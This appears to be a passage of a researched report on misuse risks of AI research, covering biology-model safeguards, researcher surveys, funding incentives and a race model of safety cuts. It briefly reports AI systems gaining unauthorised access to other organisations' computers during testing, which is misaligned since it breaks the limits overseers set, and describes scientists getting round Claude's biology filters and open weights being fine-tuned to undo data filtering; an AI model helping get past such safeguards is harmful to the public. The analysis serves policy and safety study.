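| Risk assessment | 18 | 12 |
| Risk-related evaluation | 19 | 9 |
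| Any safeguard | 21 | 17 |

About 95% of the frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of all other models, including obscure ones. Among notable models, the gap is smaller but still large. Epoch AI found safeguards for 35% of the 72 notable models, or about 25. If all the frontier language models count as notable, about four of the other 50 notable models have safeguards, or 8%.

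Universities make the vast majority of the models, although companies are far more prominent among the notable ones. This helps explain the gap, because frontier developers employ staff to test for dangerous abilities, while a doctoral student with a protein model usually has no such help. The US funding policy of July 2026 won't change this much, because it mostly doesn't cover purely computational work. The database has little information on what drug companies do in-house, and Epoch AI could identify the organisation behind only about 72% of the models.

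### What a missing record means

Epoch AI worked from papers, so it may have missed groups that considered misuse but didn't document it there. A group may have discussed misuse briefly or consulted a biosecurity expert without mentioning it in the paper, or it may have described its precautions on a website instead. A group that concluded in good faith that its model was harmless, and said so in one sentence, would also be listed in the database as having done no risk assessment.

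The method could also have missed some safeguards. Epoch AI checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard, which would catch any that the language model had wrongly credited. Among the entries without one, it checked only the notable models. The true number of documented safeguards is therefore probably somewhat higher than 38, though it would take many missed safeguards to change the overall finding.

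Many of these models may not need a safeguard. Nearly half design proteins or small molecules, and a program that improves an enzyme for washing powder doesn't obviously need a biosecurity review. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, also sets aside many tools for classification, interpretation and quality control, and concentrates on those that help people design or modify something biological.

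The published percentages don't show what share of *risky* models have safeguards, which is the figure that would settle the matter. Suppose one in ten of the 1,174 other models could do serious harm, and all 17 safeguards are on those. About 100 of the 117 risky models would still have none. If only one in fifty were risky, the same 17 safeguards would cover most of the 23 models that needed them. Epoch AI removed the safeguard information from the public version of its database, so outsiders have to request it before they can check which case is closer to reality.

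The low percentages therefore show that readers usually can't tell whether a research group considered misuse, which a short, specific note in the paper would fix. They don't prove that a thousand groups were careless. The toxicity software looked harmless to the people who built it, which is also a reason not to rely too much on a model's purpose when judging whether it could be misused.

Checks for misuse may be weaker in chemistry than in biology. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* notes that work on dual use over the past two decades has focused on biology and powerful AI, although predictive models in chemistry also carry risks.

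### Why filtering the data gives weak protection

About a third of the biology-specific models with safeguards rely on filtered training data. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, and the open-weight version of ESM3, a protein model, were both trained without certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. Leaving out this data is meant to make the models worse at dangerous tasks.

Leaving dangerous data out of training works better for a model that stays on its developer's servers. Once the weights are open, other people can fine-tune the model and may be able to restore some of what the developer left out. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that some developers excluded virology data, but the data is still on the web, and third parties may not be as cautious. For this reason, Epoch AI warns against treating a safeguard as evidence that nobody can use a model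 for harm. Some biologists also want controls on the most dangerous pathogen data.

Filtering still has some value, because undoing it takes more skill and effort than many people can manage. It is uncertain how long this will last, because AI agents (language models that can plan a task and use other software to carry it out) could do some of the work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* and the Frontier Model Forum both raise this possibility.

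Frontier developers rely mainly on filters that run while people use the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes smaller AI systems that detect restricted biology requests and pass them to a less capable model. Scientists with legitimate questions sometimes get the weaker model too. A developer can adjust these filters after release, but only if it keeps the model on servers it controls and offers access through an online interface. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's database are available solely this way. A university group would presumably struggle to pay for such an interface after its grant ran out.

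A documented safeguard may also not be switched on. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons failed to run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's review found no clear misuse. Epoch AI's method would have counted the safeguard as present throughout.

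### Working scientists and Claude

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Three cases involved viruses, and two involved venoms and toxins. The scientists had got round the company's controls, and Anthropic banned their accounts. It calls them "working scientists" and doesn't claim that they intended harm.

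Anthropic says the filters worked in two of the virus cases, where Claude's help was mostly clerical or editorial. They let the work through in the other three cases. One was a grant application for research meant to weaken a virus. The toxin projects involved new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons, but Anthropic had designed the filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concluded that filters can't reliably judge a scientist's intentions in such areas, and that it also needs to know who its users are.

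At least one of these groups had heard of dual use, because it cited articles on the subject. Anthropic couldn't tell from the chats whether the group had weighed the danger honestly. Scientists may not even know what their own work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

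The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* states as fact an intent that the company left open, while the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) repeats the company's caveat. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable. When it examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check its judgements because it withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

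Still, Anthropic could find these cases only because it runs Claude on its own servers, and the makers of an open-weight protein model would probably never hear of similar ones.

### Does laboratory work limit the danger?

People who think the danger is exaggerated emphasize that somebody still has to make and test the molecule or organism that a model designs. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable, and that nobody knows their practical value until a laboratory has produced and evaluated them.

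NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, agrees that the gap between computation and laboratory work remains a significant constraint. It adds that biological models still struggle with cases unlike their training data, including the effects of viral mutations. It summarises three studies of whether language models help novices. The first, a randomised trial, found no statistically significant benefit in hands-on laboratory tasks. In the second, more people completed their tasks with a language model's help, but the study had too few participants to rule out chance. The third found substantial benefits for tasks done entirely on a computer.

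These results suggest that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in mid-2025, when the first trial tested the models. They are much weaker evidence about experts, and the models have improved since. By September 2026 Anthropic was no longer willing to say, as it had of its 2025 models, that its models fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

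The counterargument is that models reduce laboratory work. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* describes how they replace trial and error with predictions, including some that used to require animal experiments. Suppose a laboratory looking for a new antibody can test 20 designs a month. If one design in 1,000 works, finding a working design will take 50 months on average. If a model raises the success rate to one in 100, the search will still require a laboratory, but it will take an average of five months.

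The same arithmetic would apply to a harmful project with a competent laboratory, but not if the project couldn't carry out the tests or the model's predictions were poor. Much of the dispute is therefore about which people to worry about. A lone novice mainly lacks laboratory skill, while a state programme has that skill and would gain from better designs. The Frontier Model Forum makes a similar distinction between lowering the barriers for people with little expertise and increasing the worst harm that experts could cause.

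AI agents could help novices with the computational part of the work. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on seven language models. Many scored around 80% when asked to name a suitable biological tool for a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could operate two such tools on simple tasks, though most did so unreliably. The models without open weights often refused the riskier requests. The study did not test whether anyone could make what the tools designed.

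Automated laboratories may eventually weaken the physical constraint too. NTI reports that GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Today's automated laboratories can handle particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher performs. The experts NTI interviewed expected that systems able to design, test and retrain in a continuous cycle would emerge within two to five years, and thought these might remove the need for laboratory expertise. This forecast may prove wrong, as laboratory automation has fallen short of expectations before. But model weights published in 2026 will still be in circulation by then, so a group that leaves out safeguards because laboratory work is hard is also assuming that automation won't make it easier.

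## How much do AI researchers think about misuse, and what discourages them?

Published papers seldom show whether the researchers thought about misuse, but three teams have asked researchers directly. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, asked specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, what they do to prevent misuse. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, ran what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far.

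| | Zhang and colleagues | Kaffee and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people answered | September and October 2019 | April to June 2022 | June and July 2024 |
| Who could answer | 3,030 conference authors, by email | Anyone in the field, through Twitter, Reddit and mailing lists | 99,516 authors of recent AI preprints, by email |
| Answers analysed | 524 | 48 | 4,260 |
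| Response rate | 17%, including partial answers | Unknown | 7.6%, including people who started but didn't finish |

None of these samples is representative of the field. The 4,260 people in the largest survey were 4.3% of those invited. They all answered in English, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. Zhang and colleagues' sample also had a disproportionate number of academics. Company researchers are therefore underrepresented, although companies now produce most of the notable models.

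The survey by Kaffee and colleagues is the only one of the three with detailed questions about people's own work, and it is also the weakest. Of the 256 people who began it, most stopped after the questions about themselves. With 48 answers, a result of 46% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points even if the respondents were a random sample. They weren't, and people who volunteer for a survey about misuse presumably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the results probably make the field look more attentive than it is.

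The answers are also getting old. The 2024 survey took place before reasoning models appeared, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

### Worrying about misuse in general

O'Donovan and colleagues asked people what one thing about AI worried them most, and 3,718 wrote an answer. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by "misuse", at 9.9%. The team meant "misuse" to cover incorrect or inappropriate use, but one respondent in that category feared a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Nearly a quarter of all answers concerned some kind of downstream use.

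The survey can be cited to show that researchers care about misuse or that they don't, depending on which question is used. The 10.6% comes from a question that asked for a single worry, so respondents who named unemployment, bias, hype or one of dozens of other topics may also have been concerned about malicious use. Tech Brew reports that when respondents could choose several harms from a list, 59% chose an increase in cybercrime and 77% chose misinformation.

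Still, 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The first two groups make up 87% of respondents, compared with 57% of the UK public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Researchers can consistently expect more fraud and still expect AI to do more good than harm. But a beneficial field can contain some projects that do more harm than good, so a favourable view of the whole field is weak evidence about any one project.

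Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that many respondents worried about misuse but few described a specific use. "Misuse" can then become a catch-all that leaves out who is doing what to whom. A worry this vague wouldn't help a researcher decide whether to publish a particular dataset.

### Who should take responsibility?

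O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists take responsibility for the research and leave its uses to everyone else. But two-thirds of their respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their real-world effects, which surprised the team. This is easier to agree with if "the people who create AI systems" means somebody at a large company. A doctoral student who publishes a method may not think she has created a system.

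The fuller account of the survey, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), reports that researchers and the public hold different views on who should make sure that people use AI safely. When the Alan Turing Institute (2023) asked the British public that question, the most common answer was an independent regulator, at 41%. YouGov asked Britons about AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during testing. In that case, 56% held the company that built and deployed the system most responsible, and only 14% the individual researchers or engineers. Those incidents weren't misuse by outsiders, so people might answer differently about a criminal using a published tool.

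The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation also reports that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream". In other words, they would rather consult people about how to use a technology than ask them whether to develop it while there is still time to choose a different project.

### Checking one's own project

Kaffee and colleagues' survey suggests a gap between caring about misuse and doing something about it. Of their 48 respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. At least 15 people therefore considered it important without thinking about it often.

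When the team asked respondents what they did to prevent misuse of their own work, the most common answer was that they did nothing (31.8%). Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks that seemed unlikely to be harmful, such as niche problems whose solutions wouldn't transfer to more harmful ones. Some wrote ethics statements or limited access to what they had made. Respondents thought about misuse mainly while choosing an idea and writing the paper, and less after submitting it. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often easier to identify once the dataset or model exists.

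Researchers who do nothing to prevent misuse aren't always careless. The respondents rated how vulnerable their tasks were to misuse on a scale from 1 to 5, and average ratings ranged from 2.7 for searching and mining text to 4.3 for practical applications. Someone who improves a library catalogue may have considered misuse and found nothing to prevent.

That excuse is harder to make for research on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks autonomously, where the potential for misuse is obvious. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers in this field and found that 31 acknowledged the potential for misuse. Of those 31, 24 reported no concrete countermeasure, and 15 didn't even offer general advice on defence. Only eight of the 54 papers reported a concrete countermeasure. Some researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning them, since 43% of the papers came without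 code and a few groups probably withheld it for safety. This is one small specialism, but it suggests that researchers who notice a danger often do little more than mention it.

Some researchers reject the question of misuse. For *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), van Miltenburg asked the 400 to 500 people on a mailing list for specialists in computer-generated text which dual-use problems they knew of. Only 23 replied to the survey, which he sent in October 2024. Three mentioned scams or phishing, but many of the other answers, such as energy use and the neglect of minority languages, weren't about misuse, partly because he had defined dual use broadly enough to include unintended effects. Two respondents saw little point in asking, and one of them called the question ridiculous and compared it to asking about the dangers of "matches, a hammer, a kitchen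 sink". Van Miltenburg replied that academics are paid to acquire and share knowledge, and so have some duty to think about its effects.

### Support for review before publication

Most researchers seem willing, at least in principle, to have the ethics of publishing their work discussed beforehand. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", meaning a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethics of publishing. They weren't asked to accept a veto or told how long the discussion would take. I would expect less support if the question had mentioned that review could make researchers miss a conference deadline.

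Of the same researchers, 84% said that authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said this of the trained model. In 2019, then, the norm of openness was weakest for the kind of release that usually helps an abuser most. Most respondents to the 2024 survey wanted advanced AI models to be open source, but O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define that term, so this isn't good evidence that opinion had changed.

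Researchers who want their project checked for misuse risks may have nowhere to take it. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about their institution's support for preventing misuse, and 14% said they had no access to such support. Most had an ethics board, but these boards focus on study participants.

Researchers are much more decisive when they know what the work is for. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% of all respondents said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation took up such work. This is easier to say in a survey than to do, but in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, a computer-vision project for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Unlike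 a weapons contract, published code for tracking objects has no customer or stated use to object to, which may partly explain why so much general concern leads to so few checks.

### What a research career rewards

Another discouragement is probably that checking for misuse does little for a researcher's career. Researchers get credit for being first, and another group may publish while they spend a month looking for possible abuses. Competition between companies adds to the pressure, but a doctoral student who needs two more papers to get a job feels it even when no company is involved.

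Checking a project for misuse risks can also set back the researcher who does it. If she finds no problem, she has lost some time, and if she finds a serious one, she may have to delay the paper, remove the most useful part or abandon the project. Neither result will impress a hiring committee, so even a conscientious researcher has a reason not to look too closely.

Benchmarks make the imbalance worse. A reviewer can see in seconds that a new method scores 91% where the previous best scored 88%, but has no comparable score for a fraud that never happened or a dataset that a team decided not to collect.

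Research papers reflect these priorities. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML and recorded what their authors presented as good about the work. The most common values included performance, efficiency, novelty and generalisation (how well a method works on new data). Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed any potential for harm.

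The papers came from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, before NeurIPS first required impact statements in 2020, so a newer sample would look different. Authors may also have considered harms that they had no reason to write about, and a theorem about convergence may have none worth mentioning. But these were among the field's most successful papers, and students who used them as models would have learned that they could leave out any discussion of harms.

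Few researchers learn to foresee misuse during their training, as the drug-discovery team in the previous section admitted. They don't learn much from experience either. Researchers find out within days when an experiment fails, but a misused method may harm a stranger in another country years later, after several other people have adapted it. A victim of voice cloning doesn't know whose paper made it possible, so the researcher will probably never hear about the harm.

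Believing that a technology is coming anyway can make a check seem pointless. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is only a correlation, and they weren't simply complacent, since they were also more likely to worry about privacy and about losing control of AI. The survey also supports only the existence of a general belief that such AI will arrive some day. To excuse skipping a check, a researcher would need a more specific belief, such as that a rival will publish a particular face-matching tool by spring.

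### When a harmful project still pays

Suppose, for example, that a project is worth 10 to its author, in credit and career prospects, and 20 to other people who use the results honestly. It also exposes third parties to an expected harm of 40, such as a 1% chance of damage worth 4,000. The total is 10 + 20 − 40 = −10, so the project is expected to do more harm than good. But the author gains 10 and other people bear the harm, so the project goes ahead.

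Suppose the author could run a check that prevents three-quarters of the expected harm, perhaps because she decides to leave out part of the data. The time and delay would amount to a loss of 3 for her.

| What the author does | Author | Other users | Third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes without a check | 10 | 20 | −40 | −10 |
| Publishes after a check | 7 | 20 | −10 | 17 |
| Drops the project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

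Publishing after a check is the best outcome by a wide margin, but the author does better by skipping the check. Fairly small changes would alter her choice. If she bore a tenth of the harm, she would end up with 6 whether or not she checked before publishing, and with any larger share she would prefer to check. An employer or a conference could also get her to check by making it worth more than 3 to her. Without a check, dropping the project would be her best option only if she bore more than a quarter of the harm.

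The example also shows why the usual argument that someone else would have published anyway doesn't justify publishing. Suppose there is a 90% chance that another group would have published the same thing at about the same time. The harm the author adds then falls from 40 to 4, but the benefit to users also falls, from 20 to 2. Most of her credit would otherwise have gone to the other group, so the gain in credit across both groups is only 1. The total is now −1, which is much less bad but still negative. She herself still gains 10 from publishing first.

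Researchers don't have these numbers for real projects, and most care about more than their careers. A careless author also never considers the effects on third parties, so better rewards won't help much unless something prompts her to think about them.

### Who decides which questions get asked?

In a 2022 essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans argues that whether anyone asks if an AI tool could be misused depends as much on institutional culture, economics and politics as on the science. He blames a long-standing assumption that science benefits society most when society leaves it alone. The drug-discovery researchers had good intentions, but they worked in a system that treated only a short list of pathogens and technologies as security problems. In such a system, officials devote most of their oversight resources to research they already know to be worrying, so Evans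 expects new dangers to appear where nobody is looking.

If Evans is right, an ethics course will achieve little by itself. A student could finish it with good intentions and then join a laboratory where the grant determines the problem, the benchmark determines the goal, and nobody has time set aside for anything else. Evans wants more training, and he praises iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition that teaches 6,000 students a year to consider the social context of their projects. But he also wants to change how institutions measure productivity and who counts as a "peer" in peer review. The US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, for example, includes security, legal and social-science experts in its reviews. At DARPA, the US military research agency, advisory groups on ethics and dual use have influenced both the wording of funding calls and the research.

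Evans is writing about American biosecurity, and he presents these changes as experiments that funders should document and compare. He doesn't show that any of them has prevented misuse. The survey by Kaffee and colleagues gives his view a little support, because respondents mostly considered misuse during the collaborative parts of their work, when a colleague could bring it up. The Maven petition is evidence against his view, because employees changed what their institution did. But that took thousands of people at one company, and a doctoral student with a doubt about her supervisor's dataset can't organise that kind of support.

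Evans also holds that all research is dual use, which is close to what van Miltenburg's respondent meant by the hammer and the kitchen sink. But Evans concludes that everybody should ask about misuse, while the respondent concluded that there was no point in asking. I think they disagree mostly about how much time asking would take. Ten minutes of thought is little enough to ask of every project, including the library catalogue, but a month-long review of every project would waste a great deal of time. Somebody would still have to pick out the projects that need the longer review, and the researchers who told Kaffee and colleagues that they chose safe tasks didn't explain how they knew the tasks were safe.

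## How do funders' aims and competition affect the risks taken?

Researchers usually need money before they can start, so a funder can influence a project before anyone in the laboratory has thought about misuse. When someone abuses the results, most of the harm falls on people who neither paid for the work nor did it. How much the funder suffers depends on the kind of funder. The table is simplified, since funders of the same kind vary a lot.

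| Funder | What it mainly wants | What it tends to ask about harm | What abuse may cost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science agency | Knowledge and trained researchers | Risks to study participants, and some dangerous biology | Political criticism |
| Military | An advantage over adversaries | Whether a system is reliable and lawful, and whether to keep it secret | An adversary with the same technology |
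| Company | Products, staff and a good reputation | Lawsuits, bad publicity and harm to customers | Fines and lost sales |
| Philanthropy | Progress on a chosen cause | Whatever its staff and board consider important | Damage to its own cause |
| Investor | A financial return | Anything that could reduce the company's value | At most the money invested |

### Science agencies and investors

Science agencies mostly let other scientists judge proposals. This protects research from political interference, but it also means that misuse is considered only if the agency or a reviewer thinks of it. Reviewers aren't very consistent even about scientific quality. Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) cites a study of US medical grants in which, apart from their summary verdict, two reviewers of the same proposal agreed little more often than chance. Reviewers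 also become more cautious when money is scarce, but that means they favour predictable projects, such as a proposal to improve face matching by two percentage points.

An agency can steer researchers by announcing money for a topic. Some people in the consultation said they adapted their programmes to funders' priorities instead of the gaps they thought most serious. Their field was short of money, so they had reason to complain. The Paris Peace Forum also cites evidence that funding earmarked for a topic changes the direction of research only gradually, and by about as much as funding with no topic attached. An agency that funds passenger tracking may therefore be less responsible for the popularity of tracking than one would guess from its budget.

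Investors have a more direct reason to discount harm. Suppose a start-up's product has a 1% chance of causing $4 billion in damage. The expected harm is $40 million, but an investor with $10 million in the company can't lose more than that, so the investor's expected loss is only $100,000. A careful investor will still ask about lawsuits and regulation, which can destroy a company, but will lose nothing from an abuse that no court can trace to it.

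### Military money for "basic" research

The US Department of Defense was arguably the first major investor in AI. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, collected 7,187 documents from calls for grant applications that the department issued between 2007 and 2023. They sorted and searched the documents by computer, then read selected calls closely. They were especially interested in "basic" research, which usually means the pursuit of knowledge with no particular application in mind. Some academics who wouldn't work on a weapon feel able to accept military money for basic research.

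The calls for basic research that Widder and colleagues quote still refer to military needs. In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, the US Department of Defense invited "blue sky" research without specific applications, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. It listed brain-machine interfaces to integrate "warfighters" with AI agents as one possible result. An Army call for basic research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, mentioned artillery targeting as a possible use.

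Applicants for these grants have a reason to describe how their work could serve the department, and so to choose problems that make this easy. The purpose of research can also change while it is still called "basic". In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later calls, the interfaces were for connecting soldiers to AI systems. Widder and colleagues argue that calling both "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room", because they can think of their work as unconnected to its use in war.

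These calls for proposals show what the department hoped to buy, not what anyone built. Widder and colleagues describe their analysis as indicative and chose which passages to interpret, so readers cannot work out from it how many basic-research grants are directed towards weapons. The military partly funds one of the three researchers, Gururaja, though not for this study.

Many people would answer that defence research is legitimate and protects people. The department argues that a democracy stays safe by keeping ahead of its adversaries' technology, which deters them from attacking, though Widder and colleagues reject this view. Some of the calls also aim to keep soldiers further from danger, and a country under invasion has good reason to want better drones. Widder and colleagues reply that the United States already spends more on defence than the next ten countries combined, and they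 would rather see public money go to diplomacy and de-escalation. Studying grant documents can't settle this dispute about foreign policy.

A military grant isn't careless in itself, and lawful defence isn't misuse in the sense used here. But calling research "basic" is a poor excuse for not asking about harm. For example, researchers who respond to a funding call that mentions artillery can't later say that use was unforeseeable.

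People other than the funder can also use the work. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the department, and by default it accepts such money only if its researchers remain free to publish. This is good for science, but it also lets a foreign army or a secret police force read the papers. In the passages Widder and colleagues quote, the department asks how research could help its own forces but never how others might abuse it, although the three weren't looking specifically for that question.

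### Company money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked at how much technology companies pay academics, including those who study whether AI does harm. They searched the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and recorded who had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large companies.

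Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received such money. Of the 33 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics, 19 (58%) had. Counting past jobs, internships and student fellowships as well raises the figures to 84% and 97% respectively.

Companies seem to have funded ethics researchers about as often as other AI researchers. Among all the professors working on AI, 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, which is 58%, the same share as for ethics researchers. The figure for ethics researchers has attracted attention because it seems to suggest that companies concentrate on their potential critics, but the data don't support that.

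The overall share is also uncertain, because Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine the funding of 118 of the 267 professors. The share would be 29% if none of those 118 had taken company money and 73% if all of them had. The four universities are also among the richest and best connected, so the result is weak evidence about small colleges.

None of this shows that the money changed anyone's research. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove any intention to influence academics. They argue that funding can influence research without such an intention, because a professor who hopes for another grant may drift towards questions that the company is comfortable with. They compare this with the tobacco industry, which paid for a great deal of respectable science while steering it away from the health effects of smoking. Court cases exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but nothing similar exists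 for AI, and Abdalla and Abdalla admit that they chose the comparison partly because it provokes a negative gut reaction. The best evidence they cite of actual steering is leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in some research.

Funders' aims probably affect which questions researchers ask about misuse. A company may pay for work on making a face-recognition system equally accurate for everyone, since that also improves the product, but it has less reason to pay for research into which police forces abuse the system. However, independent researchers often can't study commercial systems without the company's cooperation, so refusing its money can also mean knowing less about the harm.

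### A funder that paid for influence

Open Philanthropy, a US philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, was worried about both accidents and deliberate misuse of advanced AI. But in March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit that spent most of its effort advancing the technology. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains why.

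Open Philanthropy gave the money mainly to gain influence. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought that AI able to transform society might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations working only on reducing risk. It also hoped that a leading developer's interest would make safety research more respectable and improve the careers of people who did it.

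OpenAI at first emphasised distributing AI as widely as possible, whereas Open Philanthropy thought it might be important to keep some breakthroughs secure, partly to prevent misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement about openness, but it expected there might be some later.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money from Open Philanthropy wasn't important to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal: endorsement by a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. It was also eight times the $3.75 million, likewise over three years, that Open Philanthropy recommended later that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on AI risk (*Machine Intelligence Research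 Institute — General Support (2017)*).

Hoffman's argument makes it hard to defend the grant by saying that it made little difference to OpenAI's progress. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money, so it would probably have carried on without the grant, and the $30 million may not have sped it up much. But the less OpenAI needed the money, the more the endorsement mattered. A defender could still argue that having a say in how a powerful organisation behaved justified lending it some credibility.

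The funder planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did, but this is difficult to tell because boards do most of their work in private. Influence through a board also lasts only as long as the board is independent. Tech Brew, summarising a later New Yorker investigation, reports that allies of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have filled the board that once had the power to dismiss him.

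Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI wasn't careless, since the funder had thought about the danger more than almost anyone. It also disclosed awkward personal ties: two OpenAI researchers advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers allow for it but doesn't remove it. The published case is also one-sided, because it covers at length what the partnership might achieve but doesn't estimate the harm that might follow if the money helped OpenAI advance faster. On balance the funding looks like a justified risk, though an important part of the weighing is missing, at least in public.

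### Is the ratio really 400 to one?

The Paris Peace Forum estimates that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI capabilities, about $1 goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. However, the inputs in the paper's reference list imply a higher ratio. They put philanthropic funding at around $200 million a year and investment in capabilities at "hundreds of billions". With $200 billion the ratio would be 1,000 to one, and with $400 billion it would be 2,000 to one.

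The comparison also leaves out a lot of safety work, because it sets worldwide investment in capabilities against philanthropic money alone. It excludes what companies spend on their own safety teams and what governments spend on bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. If that spending came to a hypothetical additional $800 million a year, the ratio would fall to 200 to one with capabilities investment at $200 billion.

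Philanthropic funding for safety is tiny by comparison, probably less than 1/400 as large, but this ratio doesn't cover safety spending as a whole. Nor does any such ratio show how much spending would be enough, because checking a model for misuse may cost far less than training it.

It also matters that the small sum comes from few sources. The Forum describes how AI safety research grew after 2016 largely on one foundation's money, so a single set of preferences shaped fellowships, academic grants and new organisations at the same time. Another fund had committed some $30 million to AI safety in nine months when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed in 2022, and the fund's grantees suddenly lost their support.

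### A model of a race

Funders' aims explain why a single project might go ahead without much thought about harm. Competition gives even people who have considered the harm and want to avoid it a reason to cut back on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this works with a simple mathematical model.

Several teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, *µ*. Each also chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

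A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.7, or about 0.42. The other team's expected payoff falls to about 0.32, so it has a reason to cut its own safety. Once both are at 0.7, each has an expected payoff of 0.35, less than the 0.40 they started with.

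Neither team has a reason to stop there, so both keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5, where the added risk of any further cut would outweigh the gain in speed. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing course alone. Each team's expected payoff is now 0.25, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. If both had kept to complete safety, each would have had an expected payoff of 0.50, with no risk of disaster.

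For any number of teams, *n*, that know nothing about capabilities, the result is:

chance of disaster = 1 − *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or zero if that is negative

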